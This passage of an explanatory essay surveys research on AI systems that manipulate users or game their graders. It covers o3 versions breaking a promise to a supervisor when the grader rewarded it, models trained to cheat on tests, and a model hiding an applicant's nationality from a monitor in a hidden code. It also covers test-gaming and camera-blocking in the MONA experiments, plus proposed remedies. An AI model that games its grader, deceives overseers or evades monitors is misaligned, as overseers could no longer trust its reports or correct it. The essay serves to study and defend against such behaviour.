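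Using a longer-term measure discourages some manipulative tricks but can encourage others. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have considered training recommender systems on long-term engagement, originally in part to discourage clickbait. Optimizing for engagement over months instead of minutes weakens the incentive to show misleading headlines, but strengthens the incentive to build habits that keep people coming back. That influence would probably be harder to detect than clickbait. The same concern applies to training chatbots for long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned to do after the flattery episode.

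#### Models that learn to please their grader

In the cases so far, the system games a measure because training happens to reward it. A capable model may also infer that it is being scored and aim for the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's work.

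This is hard to detect, because a model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants high marks behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The styles were harmless ones, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure is a difference between two rates:

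grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used documents instead of telling the model what the grader wanted, because a capable model might recognize such a statement as a test. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

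They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side with the grader more, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

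| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. It nearly always kept its promise once it believed the grader would reward it for doing so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

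Training a model to cheat also seems to make it more reward-seeking. The average gap was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that another group had trained to cheat on tests. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed far less.

None of these experiments involved persuading anyone, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. The o3 versions were intermediate ones without safety training, so the percentages don't apply to a product that people used. The documents could have influenced the models in unintended ways, although the researchers matched the two sets closely to reduce that risk.

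If the finding extends to persuasion, a reward-seeking chatbot that believed its grader measured regret would keep measured regret low. Its good score would reveal little about how it would treat customers when it believed nobody was checking. Penalizing it for manipulation might only teach it what the grader penalizes. A grader that counts eight listed cues has the same weakness, so this is no reason for a developer to prefer a list to an outcome measure.

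### Taking away the incentive

An alternative to detecting and punishing manipulation is to try to design the training so that a system gains nothing by influencing people in the wrong way. Researchers have proposed several methods, each of which changes the system's objective.

#### No credit for changing the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that is hard to write a goal for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. Its method rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate state.

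For example, a bank might treat its customers' appetite for risk as delicate. Its chatbot can explain a fund fairly, which leads 25% of customers to buy, or tell stories about neighbours who got rich, which leads 30% to. Ordinary training favours the stories. Under a path-specific objective, the developer calculates how many customers would buy after each message if their appetite for risk were what it would have been after a plain factsheet. Perhaps the fair explanation would still sell to 24%, because it works by informing people, while the stories would sell to only 17%, so the chatbot would score higher by explaining the fund.

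Farquhar and colleagues proved that an optimal system trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate state. It may still change that state as a side effect, so the method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut under any amount of random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. The beliefs of a lonely person who talks to one chatbot every evening may be less stable.

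The developer has to choose a default, such as the factsheet, which brings back the problem of the baseline. The calculation also requires a model of how messages affect people, and experiments alone can't provide the figures for effects that take more than one step.

The method is also harder to apply to a persuader, which achieves almost everything by changing people's beliefs. If the bank treats all its customers' beliefs as delicate, the chatbot gains nothing by explaining the fund. If it protects only their appetite for risk, the chatbot can still gain by misleading them about the fees. The method therefore suits systems with other jobs, such as choosing videos, better than systems built to persuade.

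#### Penalizing changes in preferences

A developer can also let the system influence people but penalize it for shifting their preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports an experiment with simulated users, whose preferences changed in response to what a recommender system showed them. The table shows how the system's recommendations scored under three sets of preferences, with and without the penalty.

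| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after the system influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the system scored very well by the preferences it had produced in users and slightly below zero by the preferences they started with. A company that surveyed its current users would be asking people whose preferences the system had already changed. It would see only the top row and conclude that the penalty had made its service 30% worse.

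These figures come from a system trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. A real company would have to estimate those changes. When the researchers trained the system on estimates, the penalty still raised the sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. Estimates were less reliable for judging a system without the penalty. The estimated sum for the unpenalized system in the table was 8.91, well above the true 6.33, but still below the estimate for the penalized system.

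Some of the improvement is built in, since penalising a system for moving people away from certain preferences helps it score well by those preferences. The penalty also discourages welcome changes, so someone who would have come to love jazz might never hear any. And real people's preferences are much harder to model than those of simulated users, whose behaviour the researchers defined.

#### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

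Much of the worst manipulation takes several steps. A chatbot might spend one conversation befriending a customer and sell them a fund in the next. Suppose the friendly conversation raises the chance of a later sale from 10% to 30%, and a sale earns £100. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the friendly conversation with the extra £20 in expected revenue, even though it earned nothing at the time.

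Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to remove that credit, which they developed at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In simplified form, the two kinds of training maximize different sums at each step:

ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer may be a person or another program, but must not base the judgment on what the step led to. The chatbot can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. If the overseer sees no benefit to the customer in a long chat about her loneliness, the chatbot gets no reward for it, even if it would have led to many sales.

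The researchers tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program could pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better, held-back tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. In another setting, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor looked for references to the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught it to pass the nationality on to itself in a hidden code. The third was a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera to be rewarded twice for the same job. MONA prevented the cheating in all three settings without anyone having to detect it, and it could work well even when the overseer's judgments contained errors.

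Farquhar and colleagues make clear that the method does not prevent tricks that work immediately. Their example is a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear, and a false deadline in a single reply would be another. The method also excludes any good strategy that the overseer can't understand. For that reason, they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

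MONA also leaves the system an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving a step. An overseer who has time to read transcripts may be harder to fool than a hurried customer, but a misleading selection of true facts can still fool them.

The rule against using actual results is also hard to keep, because overseers judge better when they know what happened. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends the camera experiment, repeats the original work's warning that the protection may weaken as approval comes to depend on results, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If a bank let its overseers see which conversations had led to sales, it would gradually restore the £20 credit for befriending lonely customers.
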